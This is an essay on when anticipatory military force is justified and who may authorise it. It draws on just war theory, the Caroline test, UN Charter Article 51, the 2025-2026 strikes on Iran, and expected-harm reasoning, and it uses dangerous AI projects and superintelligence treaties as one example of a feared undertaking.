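# When a feared catastrophe justifies striking first, and who may authorise it

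## What separates sanctioned enforcement from unilateral action?

Anticipatory force is force used to stop a harm before it happens. European jurists were arguing about it by the early seventeenth century, when Alberico Gentili and Hugo Grotius wrote on the laws of war. Since 1945 much of the argument has concerned nuclear programmes, and lately it has spread to advanced AI. Both are feared projects, meaning undertakings that others believe could cause a catastrophe. Proposals to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) by treaty include force as a last resort. One such proposal is the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 California prosecutors charged a man with attacking an AI executive's home, and he pleaded not guilty (AP,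 *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026).

### The case of states A and B

Suppose state A suspects state B of building something that has a small chance of killing millions of people. A's intelligence officers are fairly sure the project exists, but they cannot agree on how small the chance is. B's government denies everything and turns inspectors back at the border. A has aircraft that could destroy the facility.

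The thing might be a weapon, a laboratory pathogen or a large AI training run, and B might intend the harm or merely be careless about it. It matters more whether B ever agreed to admit inspectors and whether anyone besides A shares A's fear, but these facts are missing from the story.

If A bombs the facility, its strike could be preemption or prevention. Preemption is force against an attack or harm that is about to happen, while prevention is force against a danger that may develop later but is not yet imminent. A harm is imminent when it is so close that no other way to stop it remains.

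*Self-Defense in an Imperfect World* (Chris Brown, 2003), a short essay from the months before the Iraq war, takes the conventional view that a state may strike first only against an immediate threat. Brown treats preemption as an extension of self-defence, since a state need not wait for the aggressor's first blow. He argues that prevention cannot be justified this way, because a state that faces a later danger has other ways to respond, and because no state in an insecure world could meet every possible future threat with force. He notes that many observers accepted Israel's 1967 strike on the Egyptian air force as preemptive, since Israel had good reason to expect an attack that might have been fatal. Far fewer accepted its 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was still under construction. Brown allows that people can contest both judgements.

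By this test A's strike would be prevention, because B has not finished the project and A can still press for inspections, bargain, impose sanctions or prepare defences. It would become preemption if A learned, say, that B meant to start the machine tomorrow and that nobody could talk B's government out of it in time. If nothing can stop the machine once it runs, the last chance to act comes at start-up, which may be months before anyone dies. A could then claim imminence while the harm was still some way off, a complication that Brown's examples do not raise. The claim would not be absurd, but it would rest entirely on A's technical judgement about a machine it has never inspected.

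Imminence is also easy to confuse with last resort, the condition that every less harmful means with a reasonable chance of success has been tried or ruled out. If A exhausted sanctions and diplomacy while the danger was still years away, it would meet this condition without facing imminent harm.

In *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, Ezekiel Vergara argues that a war is preemptive if it responds to a certain and unjustified violation of rights, even one that is not near in time. Force against a wrong that is certain but distant is therefore preemptive for Vergara and preventive for Brown. The danger A fears is both distant and improbable, so its use of force would be preventive under either definition, and choosing between them would not help its case.

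Governments have not always distinguished "preemptive" from "preventive" force. The US National Security Strategy of September 2002 used "preemptive" throughout and referred to "adapting" the requirement of imminence. Kaufman (2005) points out in *What's Wrong with Preventive War?* that "adapting" the requirement could mean keeping it or getting rid of it. Most readers took the document as an endorsement of preventive force.

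### Whether force is right, and who may decide

Both words classify strikes by the state of the danger, not by who may order them. Who may order a strike depends on authorisation, which is permission to use force given by a recognised body through a procedure agreed in advance.

Whether the danger from B is grave enough to warrant bombing is a separate question from whether A may do the bombing. People often confuse the two, wrongly inferring that A may bomb because the danger warrants it, or that the danger cannot warrant bombing because A has no right to do it.

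Kaufman separates the question of whether preventive war can be justified from the question of who may authorise it. He argues that it can be justifiable, both in the just war tradition and in ordinary morality, if it meets the general requirements for going to war, such as necessity and proportionality (the harm done must not be excessive compared with the harm it is expected to prevent). But under the United Nations Charter, he argues, only the Security Council may order preventive force, while individual states may use force only in self-defence. So A could be right about B, and right that bombing is the only remedy left, and still have no authority to bomb. Individual states would regain the right to use preventive force only if the Council proved wholly ineffective, and Kaufman thinks that, despite its failings, the Council is not wholly ineffective.

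A body with the authority to order a strike can still order it too early or on bad intelligence. Kaufman reads France's opposition to the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a complaint about timing. France seems to have accepted that the Security Council could act before a threat was imminent, but objected that the inspections needed more time.

Brown connects the two questions by imagining a world body with fair procedures and the power to enforce its rulings. A preventive strike by a single state would then be plainly illegitimate, because the state could refer its rival's project to the body, which would investigate and deal with it. Preemption would be legitimate only in the rare case of a surprise attack that left no time for a referral. The actual world has no court that can rule on every dispute and no international police force, and Brown accepts that states must sometimes act outside the official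 institutions. He still wants them to reject prevention as a national strategy, because a state that tries to remove every possible threat commits itself to "an endless series of wars to end all wars". He thinks states should build defences and contain the danger instead.

That advice fits a hostile government with an army. It fits B less well if the worry is an accident, since a threat of retaliation does nothing to stop a pathogen from leaking, and there may be no defence to build. This is a real gap in the case against preventive force, and people who fear a single irreversible disaster tend to emphasise it. It bears on whether force could be right, but it doesn't strengthen A's claim to be the one who decides.

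### Enforcing a rule and making a demand

Sanctioned enforcement is authorised force used to uphold a published rule against someone who was warned and could have complied. Unilateral action is force that a state, group or individual uses on their own judgement, without authorisation.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why the warning matters. He campaigns for a treaty against superintelligence, backed by force, and argues that this differs from calling for violence. Lawful force, he writes, is meant to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". Taxpayers know that if they pay, nobody will come for them with a gun. He concedes that a bullet does the same damage whoever fires it, and that laws can be thoroughly unjust. A peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest can predict and avoid the lord's violence but is still badly treated.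 People gain from lawful force because it leaves only a few possible sources of violence, whose rules they can learn.

Avoidability alone does not separate sanctioned enforcement from unilateral action. Suppose A announces that it will bomb the facility on Friday unless B opens it. B has a warning and a way to comply, so A's force is predictable and avoidable, as it is in a protection racket. A's action is still unilateral because A wrote the rule, judged the breach and will carry out the penalty, and B never accepted any of this.

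If B had signed a treaty giving the inspectors a right of entry, then by turning them away it broke a rule it had agreed to, and a body other than A can say so. If the inspectors were A's own, B refused a demand from another state. The two cases look the same at the border, and news coverage might not distinguish them. Even in the treaty case, B's breach does not by itself authorise A to punish it. A's bombing would count as sanctioned enforcement only if a body entitled to authorise force had decided to do so.

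### State and private force

Authorisation is also a separate matter from being a state. Both kinds of actor can have it or lack it.

| | With authorisation | Without authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| State | A police raid under a statute | A strike by one state on its own judgement |
| Private person | A citizen's lawful defence of another person | A vigilante attack |

The police raid is the model for sanctioned enforcement. A legislature published the rule, the people raided could have obeyed it, and a court can review what the officers did.

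A citizen who pulls an attacker off a stranger doesn't need to ask permission, because the law already permits anyone to do this if the threat is real and the response is proportionate. Authorisation can therefore be a standing permission as well as an order given for a particular case. States have a standing permission too. The UN Charter preserves their right of self-defence and requires them to report any use of it to the Security Council immediately. If state B's bombers were on the runway, state A might act alone and still be authorised. Lawyers dispute how far that permission extends before an attack begins, but it most clearly covers an attack already under way, and a small chance of a later catastrophe is far from that case.

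So A, as the story stands, belongs in the same category as the vigilante. They differ in many ways, including the damage they can do and what people at home think of them, but their reasoning is alike. Both believe that the danger is real and that the proper authorities will not act in time, and both have appointed themselves to act instead.

One reader who replied to Yudkowsky accepted that predictable enforcement of norms is better than vigilantism but denied that the line runs between states and everyone else. In this reader's account, Parliament's war against Charles I drew its legitimacy from fidelity to norms that the Crown was violating, not from Parliament's standing as part of the state. States whose rulers routinely make exceptions to their own rules can be as capricious as any mob. The table partly reflects this objection, since it groups states that act without authorisation with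 vigilantes. The rest is harder to accommodate, because if fidelity to a norm can replace authorisation, anyone convinced of their own fidelity can claim it, including vigilantes, who tend to have strong convictions.

### Degrees of authorisation

Within a working state, sanctioned enforcement is fairly easy to tell apart from unilateral action, because the state successfully claims to be the only source of legitimate force in its territory and its courts settle doubtful cases. Nobody holds such a monopoly over states, so authorisation between them comes in degrees.

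The highest form of authorisation is a Security Council resolution that orders B to admit inspectors and permits force if B refuses. To get it, A must persuade governments that do not share its interests, including five that can each veto the resolution. B accepted the Council's authority when it joined the UN, long before the quarrel began.

A treaty body comes next. Its inspectors may have a right of entry and its council may find B in breach, but its authority is clearest over states that joined. A coalition of powers ranks below that. A has at least had to convince other governments, which is some check on a mistaken reading of the satellite pictures. But the members chose one another and may share the same intelligence and fears, and B never agreed to be judged by them. A's government acting alone comes last. A vote in A's parliament may settle the matter for A's citizens, but not for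 B.

Real cases fall between these steps. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without a Security Council resolution, because Russia and China would have vetoed one. A motion to condemn the bombing then failed by twelve votes to three, and the twelve included Malaysia and Argentina, which do not reliably side with NATO. Brown thinks this gave NATO some legitimacy, and that general approval of this kind can count for as much as a formal vote in favour. He is probably right that it gave NATO some legitimacy, but declining to condemn a war is much weaker than permitting it, and the vote came after the bombing had started. Brown himself remarks that rich and powerful states can usually buy votes fairly easily.

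His doubts also apply to the top of the scale. A veto can block action that nearly everyone supports, and in the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, governments representing well under a tenth of the world's population can form a two-thirds majority. A widely recognised procedure can therefore represent people badly, which weakens the moral weight of a Council decision but does not strengthen A's claim to decide instead.

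The timing of the permission matters too. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would let its council recommend force, but also let any single member use force first and face the council's review afterwards. Such a review can deter a reckless government that expects to be punished for a mistake, but it cannot undo the deaths a strike has caused.

Even unilateral actions can differ in how open they are to scrutiny. Brown accepts that states will judge their own case in an extreme emergency, but he asks them to explain their reasoning publicly and seek approval through every available channel. Suppose A publishes its evidence, asks the Council for a vote, loses, and bombs anyway. Its action is as unilateral as a raid it never admits to, but other governments could use the evidence to check whether A had been right.

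## When does international law allow a state to strike first?

Under international law, every state may defend itself against an attack already under way. Lawyers who ask how much earlier a state may act usually start with the burning of an American steamboat in 1837.

### The Caroline test

According to the encyclopedia article *Caroline affair*, William Lyon Mackenzie began an uprising in the British colony of Upper Canada in December 1837, after giving up on peaceful reform. Government forces soon drove him out, and he regrouped with American volunteers on an island in the Niagara River. The American steamer *Caroline* carried supplies to them. On 29 December a British party crossed to the American shore, boarded the boat, set it on fire and let it drift towards the falls. The next morning a Buffalo newspaper, reproduced in Naval Marine Archive's *Various American press reports concerning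 the Caroline during the Rebellion of 1837*, reported twenty-two dead, though later accounts usually name one.

The American secretary of state demanded an explanation of the "outrage", and the colony's lieutenant-governor defended the raid as necessary self-defence, according to Naval Marine Archive's *The case of Alexander McLeod*. *Caroline affair* reports that in 1841 a new secretary of state, Daniel Webster, said Britain would have to show that the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

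"Instant" means the danger must be immediate, so a rebellion that might revive in the spring would not count. "Overwhelming" means it must be more than a nuisance that a government could put up with. "No choice of means" is a strict form of last resort. Webster wanted Britain to explain why it could not have warned the people on board, waited for daylight, or seized the boat instead of burning it. Taken literally, "no moment for deliberation" would rule out any planned strike, including the raid itself. It makes more sense as a bar on acting alone while there is still time to complain to the other government or ask for help. Webster also required that the British had done nothing unreasonable or excessive, which is a proportionality condition.

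Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted the test in 1842 and argued that the raid met it. Webster let the matter drop, and no court ever ruled on it. The most famous formula for striking before an attack therefore comes from a case in which the rebels were already fighting, and from a time when no general treaty prohibited war.

### Articles 2(4) and 51

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. There are two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

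Lawyers disagree about whether those last words mean that the attack must have started. On the strict reading they do, and Mary Ellen O'Connell says in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* that this excludes force against an attack that is not yet occurring. Other lawyers point to the word "inherent". They argue that the Charter did not create the right of self-defence, so the older customary right survives, with Webster's formula as its limit. Nicholas Tsagourias rejects the strict reading in Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025), but takes a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice as support for it. The judges, however, said that they expressed no view on imminent attacks because neither party had raised the issue.

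A third position would allow force against dangers that are still developing. Most international lawyers consider it untenable, according to Marko Milanovic, as summarised by Middle East Eye. The Institute of International Law (2026), a learned society of jurists, restated its 2007 resolution that preventive self-defence has no legal basis without "an actual or manifestly imminent armed attack". That wording is more permissive than the strict reading, but it leaves any danger that is not yet manifestly imminent to the Security Council.

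### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council can act before an attack, because Article 39 of the United Nations Charter covers any "threat to the peace" and does not require the threat to be imminent. In January 1992 the Council's members declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was itself such a threat. After finding a threat, the Council can demand inspections and impose sanctions. Article 42 permits military action if the Council considers that measures short of force would be inadequate or have proved so, which means it need not try each one first. The Council has no army of its own, so in practice it authorises willing states to use "all necessary means", as it did in 1990 after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

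A UN Security Council resolution authorising force needs nine votes out of fifteen and no vote against from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The prospect of a veto can prevent a vote. In March 2003 the United States and Britain abandoned a draft on Iraq that France had said it would oppose. If a resolution fails, force remains prohibited.

Permanent members can also use the veto to protect their own projects and those of their friends. In March 2026 the United States and its allies clashed with Russia and China over Iran's nuclear programme at a meeting on sanctions (Al-Monitor, *US and allies clash with Russia and China over Iran nuclear program*, 2026), and the two sides were very unlikely to agree on the use of force.

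### Attempts to loosen imminence

The US National Security Strategy of 2002 gave the best-known reason for relaxing the rule. Armies used to mass at a border before attacking, but terrorists or a hostile state with weapons of mass destruction might give no such sign. The Strategy concluded that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting early, even if the time and place of the attack were uncertain.

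This was a policy document, and the government's lawyers did not fully adopt its position. Brian Finucane, who helped draft American notifications to the Security Council, points out in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) that Washington did not defend the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preventive self-defence. It argued that Iraq had broken the terms of a Council ceasefire resolution.

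Michael Schmitt put the idea into legal form in 2003 and returned to it in Articles of War's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). His test depends on the "last window of opportunity" rather than on how soon the attack will come. A state may strike if its enemy has irrevocably committed itself to an attack and has the capability to carry it out, and if the state will soon lose its chance to defend itself effectively. If any of these conditions is not met, the strike is preventive and unlawful unless the Security Council has approved it. The test is less strict than Webster's about timing but requires substantial evidence of the enemy's intentions.

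The UN High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, which Secretary-General Kofi Annan had appointed, took another route in *A More Secure World* (2004). It left imminence in place for states acting alone and concentrated on how the Council should decide. The panel offered five criteria for the Council's votes on force:

- seriousness of threat: the danger is clear and grave enough to justify force on its face
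- proper purpose: the main aim is to stop that danger, whatever other motives are present
- last resort: the Council has explored every other option and has reasonable grounds to think that none would work
- proportional means: the scale, length and intensity of the action are the minimum needed
- balance of consequences: force has a reasonable chance of success and is unlikely to leave things worse than inaction would

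Governments did not adopt the list at their summit the following year, but the panel's advice to worried states is still quoted. The panel said that a state with good evidence for preventive action should take that evidence to the Council. If the Council refuses, the panel argued, there will "by definition" be time for persuasion, deterrence and containment. iranians.global's *Expert Opinions* quotes this advice against an Israeli attack on Iran, attributing it to Annan. The argument assumes that states can always stop a distant danger later. If the weapon will soon be deep underground, the chance to stop it may pass long before anyone could call an attack imminent.

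Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, made imminence itself more elastic. His eighth principle, which he published in 2012, lists five circumstances to weigh:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack belongs to a continuing pattern of armed activity
- the likely scale of the harm
- whether a later chance to act effectively would probably cause less collateral harm

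Under Bethlehem's principles, a state does not have to know where an attack will come or exactly what form it will take, provided it has "a reasonable and objective basis" for thinking one is imminent. Bethlehem wrote the principles for attacks by non-state groups, so applying them to a government's weapons programme requires further argument. The Chatham House Principles, a similar text that Tsagourias also quotes, expressly include the risk of misjudging the danger as a factor, which Bethlehem's list does not.

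### The reply that every state could use the looser test

The High-level Panel rejected the case for unilateral preventive force: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." Any government can invoke a legal test, including governments that the test's authors distrust.

Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) compares two of Schmitt's judgements. In 2022 Schmitt rejected Russia's claim to be defending itself against Ukraine, and listed the capability to attack among the conditions of lawful self-defence. In 2025, when nobody claimed that Iran had a nuclear weapon, Schmitt suggested that likely "near-term acquisition" might be enough, because Iran could assemble a weapon unseen and hide it underground. This leaves unclear whether near-term means a week or a year, and whether a state with weak bombs may strike sooner than one with bunker-busters because its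 window of opportunity closes earlier. If a careful scholar can relax a condition within three years, a government that wants a war will do so faster.

The same post counts four states that have claimed the right to act in a last window: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and, in its letter on the 2025 strikes, Israel. It contrasts them with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose ministers declared that Article 51 "should not be re-written or re-interpreted". This is strong evidence that the looser test is not yet customary law, which depends on what states generally do and accept as binding. It doesn't support Webster's test either, because the same bloc opposes any strike before an attack has begun. A joint communiqué is also weaker evidence of each government's view than separate legal opinions would be.

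A state accused of posing a threat can also use a looser test to justify striking its accuser first. Suppose A's aircraft are fuelled and its ministers have announced that B's facility must be destroyed. B faces an enemy with the intention and the means to attack, and bombing A's runways may be its last chance to save the facility. B would have a better claim than A under Schmitt's test, and perhaps under Webster's. Schmitt could answer that there is generally no right to defend against lawful self-defence, but during the crisis each state would decide for itself which of them was acting lawfully.

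### The strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The day before Israel's attack, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel told the Security Council that it had acted in the last window of opportunity.

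Tsagourias thinks the claim succeeds, even if timing is the only test. He cites Iranian leaders' calls for Israel's destruction, attacks by armed groups that Iran supports, and the agency head's estimate in April that a weapon was "a matter of months, not years" away. He argues that a right of self-defence that began only after a nuclear attack would be meaningless, because the state may by then be unable to defend itself.

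Other facts weaken Israel's case. The US director of national intelligence had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon, and American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet on 15 June. Schmitt concluded that the strike failed the traditional test. Under his own test, he found a "colorable" argument on each side, but Israel's required a generous reading of all three conditions. Milanovic called the strike "almost certainly illegal".

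In *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (Just Security, 2025), Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany agreed with Milanovic about prevention but thought he had chosen the wrong legal framework. Israel and Iran had attacked each other directly in 2024, and groups backed by Iran were still firing at Israel. If these attacks were part of one continuing war, Israel did not need a new imminent attack to justify each operation, although necessity and proportionality still limited what it could do.

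Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates condemned the attack, while the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Legal experts in Prothom Alo's *Debate rages over legality of Israel's attack on Iran* worried that some states were implicitly endorsing a looser rule. But affirming that a state has a right to self-defence doesn't mean accepting that it used the right lawfully. In 1981, by contrast, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's strike on Osirak.

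On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel launched a new war on Iran. The United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) invoked Article 51, argued that imminence should be judged in light of Iran's conduct since 1979, and claimed that Washington had exhausted peaceful measures. Six weeks later Reed Rubinstein, the legal adviser, emphasised a different argument in the U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He wrote that the government "does not rely on a theory of imminence" because it was continuing an armed conflict that had never ended. In his view, a state in such a conflict need not reassess even necessity and proportionality, a position that goes well beyond Cohen and Shany's.

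Finucane answered in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) that the rules on how to fight apply in any armed conflict, and that the capture of one soldier can create one. Those rules do not settle who had the right to start the fighting. If they did, Russia's earlier fighting in Ukraine would have excused its 2022 invasion. President Trump had also declared an "Official END" to the 2025 war, and Rubinstein's main authority, a speech by a former legal adviser, concerned armed groups against which a state had already *lawfully* used force. The first objection is the hardest to answer because it would stand even if the earlier conflict had never stopped.

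Most lawyers who spoke up agreed with Finucane. More than a hundred signed a letter in Just Security calling the strikes a clear violation of the Charter, and the Institute of International Law also condemned them. Some defended the strikes, as Duke University's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) did. Spain and, at first, Britain restricted military cooperation with the United States, but some Western governments reacted mildly or with approval. Shany and Cohen took this as a sign of dissatisfaction with the rule itself. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) replies that the overwhelming majority of the UN's 193 members still have an interest in keeping the rule. A court is unlikely to settle the matter because states rarely take such disputes to court. In June, Iran again invoked self-defence, this time to justify its retaliation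 for new American strikes in the south of the country, according to the Times of Oman's *Tehran cites UN self-defence clause for retaliatory strikes on US* (2026).

### States A and B under each test

A knows only that there is a small chance of disaster and knows nothing of B's plans, so it has no good claim to self-defence. The tests begin to give different answers once A learns more.

| Test | Small chance, B's plans unknown | B has resolved to attack and will soon hide an unfinished weapon | B will attack tomorrow | B's machine may cause an accident |
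|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Article 51 | No | No | No | No |
| Webster's formula | No | No | Yes, if nothing else can stop B | No |
| Schmitt's last window | No | Only if "near-term" capability is enough | Yes | No |
| Bethlehem's principles | Probably not | Arguable | Yes | No |
| Council vote under the panel's criteria | Not yet, since A can still try sanctions | Possible | Possible, if it votes in time | Possible |

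The first column's entry for Bethlehem's principles is "probably" because they set no minimum probability. A could argue that millions of deaths outweigh a low probability, and the principles include no rule for weighing the two. The second column resembles Israel's account of Iran, which explains why that case divided supporters of a looser test.

The accident column applies if B is running a careless laboratory or training a dangerous AI system with no hostile intent. All the self-defence tests presuppose an armed attack, and carelessness is not one, even if it could kill many people. International law has a separate plea of necessity for a state facing "a grave and imminent peril". But under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, that plea cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule that binds states without exception, and lawyers widely count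 the ban on aggression as one. A would therefore have to persuade the Security Council that B's project was a threat to the peace. If B or a close ally held a veto, A would probably have no lawful way to use force without B's consent.

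## How likely and how grave must a threat be before force is justified?

A strike can be illegal and still be morally right. A's ministers may wonder whether they ought to leave millions of people at risk, even if they cannot lawfully bomb B's facility. Most philosophers who take up this question look first at what B intends and what it has already done. Others compare the deaths a strike might prevent with the deaths it might cause.

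### Walzer's three conditions

Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), thinks Webster's formula makes a state wait too long. He would allow a state to strike first against a "sufficient threat", even if an attack is not imminent. The enemy must have a manifest intent to injure and be preparing actively enough to make that intent a real danger. Waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, must also greatly increase the risk.

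Walzer relaxes the requirement that an attack be imminent but still wants solid evidence of a threat. Boastful speeches and insults don't count. Neither does building weapons in an ordinary arms race, unless it breaks a limit the two sides have formally or tacitly accepted. B's project would therefore look more threatening if B had once agreed not to pursue it.

Walzer's main example is the Six Day War of 1967. In mid-May Egypt put its forces on maximum alert and began massing troops in the Sinai. It then expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and President Nasser announced that if war came Egypt would aim to destroy Israel. Walzer doubts that Egypt meant to attack first, because Nasser would probably have been delighted to keep the straits closed and his army on the border without a war. But Egypt could leave its regular troops there indefinitely,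 while Israel depended on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long. Diplomacy was also failing. Walzer concludes that Israel's first strike on 5 June was legitimate even though no attack was imminent.

He still rejects preventive war. He argues that soldiers positioned to attack are already instruments of an aggressive intention, but soldiers whose country may become dangerous one day are doing nothing wrong, and "it will always be a charge against us" that we killed them.

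If A fears only an accident, its case fails Walzer's test of intent, because a laboratory that leaks a pathogen doesn't mean to hurt anyone. Walzer was writing about armies, and his general formula covers threats to a state's territory or independence. It makes no separate provision for graver dangers, even a project that might kill everyone.

### Luban's exception for rogue states

In *Preventive War* (2004), David Luban judges a rule permitting preventive war by the results it would have if most states followed it most of the time. In its simplest form, the rule would let a state attack an emerging threat whenever doing so was more advantageous than waiting until an attack was imminent.

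Luban expects the rule to cause far too many wars. India and Pakistan could each claim a right to attack the other, and the Cold War superpowers could have done the same whenever one saw a military opening. Reasonable people would disagree about the estimates behind each decision, and people under pressure estimate badly. Leaders cannot accurately judge the likelihood of a distant attack, and once they go to war, nobody will ever learn whether that attack would have come. The rule would also create some of the threats it was meant to remove. If two rivals may each attack on a guess, each has good reason to fear the other, and that fear permits each to strike. Governments could abuse the rule too, but Luban gives this less weight because his other objections apply even to honest leaders.

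Supporters of prevention usually reply by pointing to the 1930s. *The "Bush doctrine"*, which makes a case for preventive war against rogue states, cites Winston Churchill's view that statesmen deserve no credit for putting off a war that their country's safety requires. Luban accepts that Britain and France might have avoided a world war by attacking Germany in 1935 or 1936, but he thinks the example works only because Hitler's regime glorified violence, practised it and was rearming. He therefore allows preventive war against a "rogue state", one whose militarism, ideology, record of violence and growing capability make an attack very likely. He treats imminence here as a matter of probability instead of time, and suggests 80% as an illustrative threshold.

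A patient government could reach 80% simply by looking further ahead. If the chance of attack is 10% a year, the chance of at least one attack passes 80% in a little over fifteen years:

1 − (1 − 0.10)^15.3 ≈ 0.80

Luban refuses to call that attack imminent. An enemy with a 10% chance of attacking this year probably does not intend to attack, and the high total reflects only the possibility that circumstances will change. A would need facts about B's history, policy and intentions to support its estimate.

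Luban also allows only the likely victim to use the exception, so the United States could not have relied on it in 2003, because Saddam Hussein's weapons would have threatened Iran or perhaps Israel. The danger must be an armed attack on people's basic rights. If a threat to prosperity were enough, Japan could have justified attacking Pearl Harbor as a way to protect its supply of raw materials. Luban also worries about harm that states cause without aiming at anyone. Toxic waste can kill people just as terrorism can, but a rule that covered both might make every large emitter of greenhouse gases a legitimate target.

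The exception would therefore cover B if B had a history of aggression and were arming to attack A. It would not cover a careless B, even if B's accident could kill more people than any rogue state could kill on purpose. Extending the exception to such accidents would also remove one of its main limits, that only likely victims may use force, because a project that endangers everyone makes every state a likely victim.

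### McMahan on people who have not attacked anyone

Jeff McMahan's *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* focuses more on the people a preventive war would kill. He calls a person liable to force if, because of something they have done, the force would not wrong them. If liability requires posing a threat, Walzer's soldiers are not yet liable, but McMahan thinks some people are liable before they pose one.

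McMahan points out that all defence is directed at the future, because nobody can defend against harm that has already happened. An attack in progress matters largely as evidence that more harm is coming, and good evidence is sometimes available much earlier. He imagines that you have an illness that will paralyse you for a time, starting next week. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you while you are helpless. You overhear him discussing the plan with an accomplice and find the details in his diary, but he persuades the police that you are deluded, and only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill your enemy first if nothing else will save you, because he has made himself responsible for the danger by starting to carry out his plan. McMahan also argues that a firm intention would be enough, even without any preparations.

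A high probability of harm cannot by itself make someone liable. A five-year-old might have a rare combination of genes that gives him a greater than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer. McMahan allows that society might be permitted to keep the boy away from other people, but this would wrong him, and society would owe him as normal and happy a life as it could arrange. The danger may be better established than in the paralysis case, but the boy is not liable, because he has done nothing to create it.

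A state can become liable through an earlier offence that also makes a later attack more likely. If Iraq had kept weapons of mass destruction in 2003, it would have broken its ceasefire terms and increased the danger to its neighbours. The breach alone might not have justified war, but the breach and the danger together might have. The same reasoning would strengthen A's case if B had signed an inspection treaty and then turned the inspectors away.

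But the leaders who plan an attack are seldom practical targets, and bombs mostly hit other people. The soldiers who would carry out the attack may know nothing about it. Conscripts bear very little responsibility, and some of the soldiers will have left the army before the attack begins. McMahan concludes that a preventive war would kill many people whose position is close to the boy's, so it can be justified only if it would prevent a disaster grave enough to override their right not to be attacked. He doubts that governments can often prove that such a disaster is coming. He suggests counting the correct forecasts in last year's newspapers to see how poorly anyone predicts the behaviour of states.

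A research accident complicates this further, since there may be no hostile plan. On McMahan's principle, a director at B's facility who understood the danger and hid it would bear some responsibility for it. The technicians might have been told the machine was safe, and the cleaners would probably not know about the danger.

### The expected-harm test

Once a large enough disaster can override the rights of innocent people, A needs some way to decide what is large enough. A common proposal multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. A should act only if

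fall in probability × harm > expected cost of acting

The harm done by a strike includes every death it would cause, whether directly or through the events that follow. The law and economics scholars Posner and Sykes (2005) take a related approach in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*. They model a state's decision to use force against a rogue state and argue that, under certain conditions, the law might properly allow self-defence before a threat is imminent.

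Suppose B's project is real and has a 1% chance of killing 10 million people, which is 100,000 expected deaths. A strike would halve the chance to 0.5% and so save 50,000 expected lives. Because it would cause only 20,000 expected deaths, it passes the test. These expected figures are averages over many similar cases, and in 199 cases out of 200 the strike would kill people without preventing any disaster.

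Now suppose A merely suspects a project, and only one suspected project in twenty is real. The expected saving falls to 2,500 lives, but the expected loss stays at 20,000 because the bombs do as much damage if the laboratory is harmless. A would have to be at least 40% sure that the project was real for the expected saving to match the loss.

If the harm rises to 8 billion deaths, roughly everyone alive, a strike on the same one-in-twenty suspicion now saves 2 million expected lives and passes easily. It would still pass if only one suspected project in 1,000 were real. But a strike on another country can start a war. If it adds a 1% chance of a war that kills 500 million people, it causes another 5 million expected deaths and fails.

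| A's assumptions | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project is real, 10 million at risk | 50,000 | 20,000 | Passes |
| One suspected project in 20 is real, 10 million at risk | 2,500 | 20,000 | Fails |
| One in 20 is real, 8 billion at risk | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | Passes |
| One in 20 is real, 8 billion at risk, 1% added chance of a war that kills 500 million | 2,000,000 | 5,020,000 | Fails |

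A's air force might make a decent estimate of the 20,000 deaths from the strike itself, but at these stakes the estimate hardly matters, because neither of the last two results would change if the strike killed ten times as many people. The answer now depends on whether the chance of a wider war is above or below a threshold of just under 0.4%. An adviser who puts the chance at 0.3% will recommend bombing, and one who puts it at 0.5% will oppose it. A can't determine which adviser is right, because no record of similar events is good enough. The one-in-twenty figure is just as uncertain. If it should have been one in five, the strike would save 8 million expected lives and pass despite the danger of war.

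The test also assumes that A's strike would halve the danger, but the strike might reduce it by less or even make B work faster in secret. Very large stakes magnify every such error. The formula still gives a definite answer, but that answer mostly reflects A's own guesses.

Adding up lives also hides who bears the risk. Blum and Luban (2014), in *Unsatisfying Wars*, argue that a state has no right to reduce its own risk to zero, because using force to do so moves the risk onto other people, many of them innocent. They propose that states must put up with a morally justified level of bearable risk, and should generally not weigh security threats more heavily than risks from other sources. If a country tolerates a certain risk from disease or crime but would go to war over a smaller one from a foreign enemy, it is probably misjudging the enemy. *Risking aggression* goes further and argues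 that global peace requires states to accept some risk of being attacked, which rules out preventive war.

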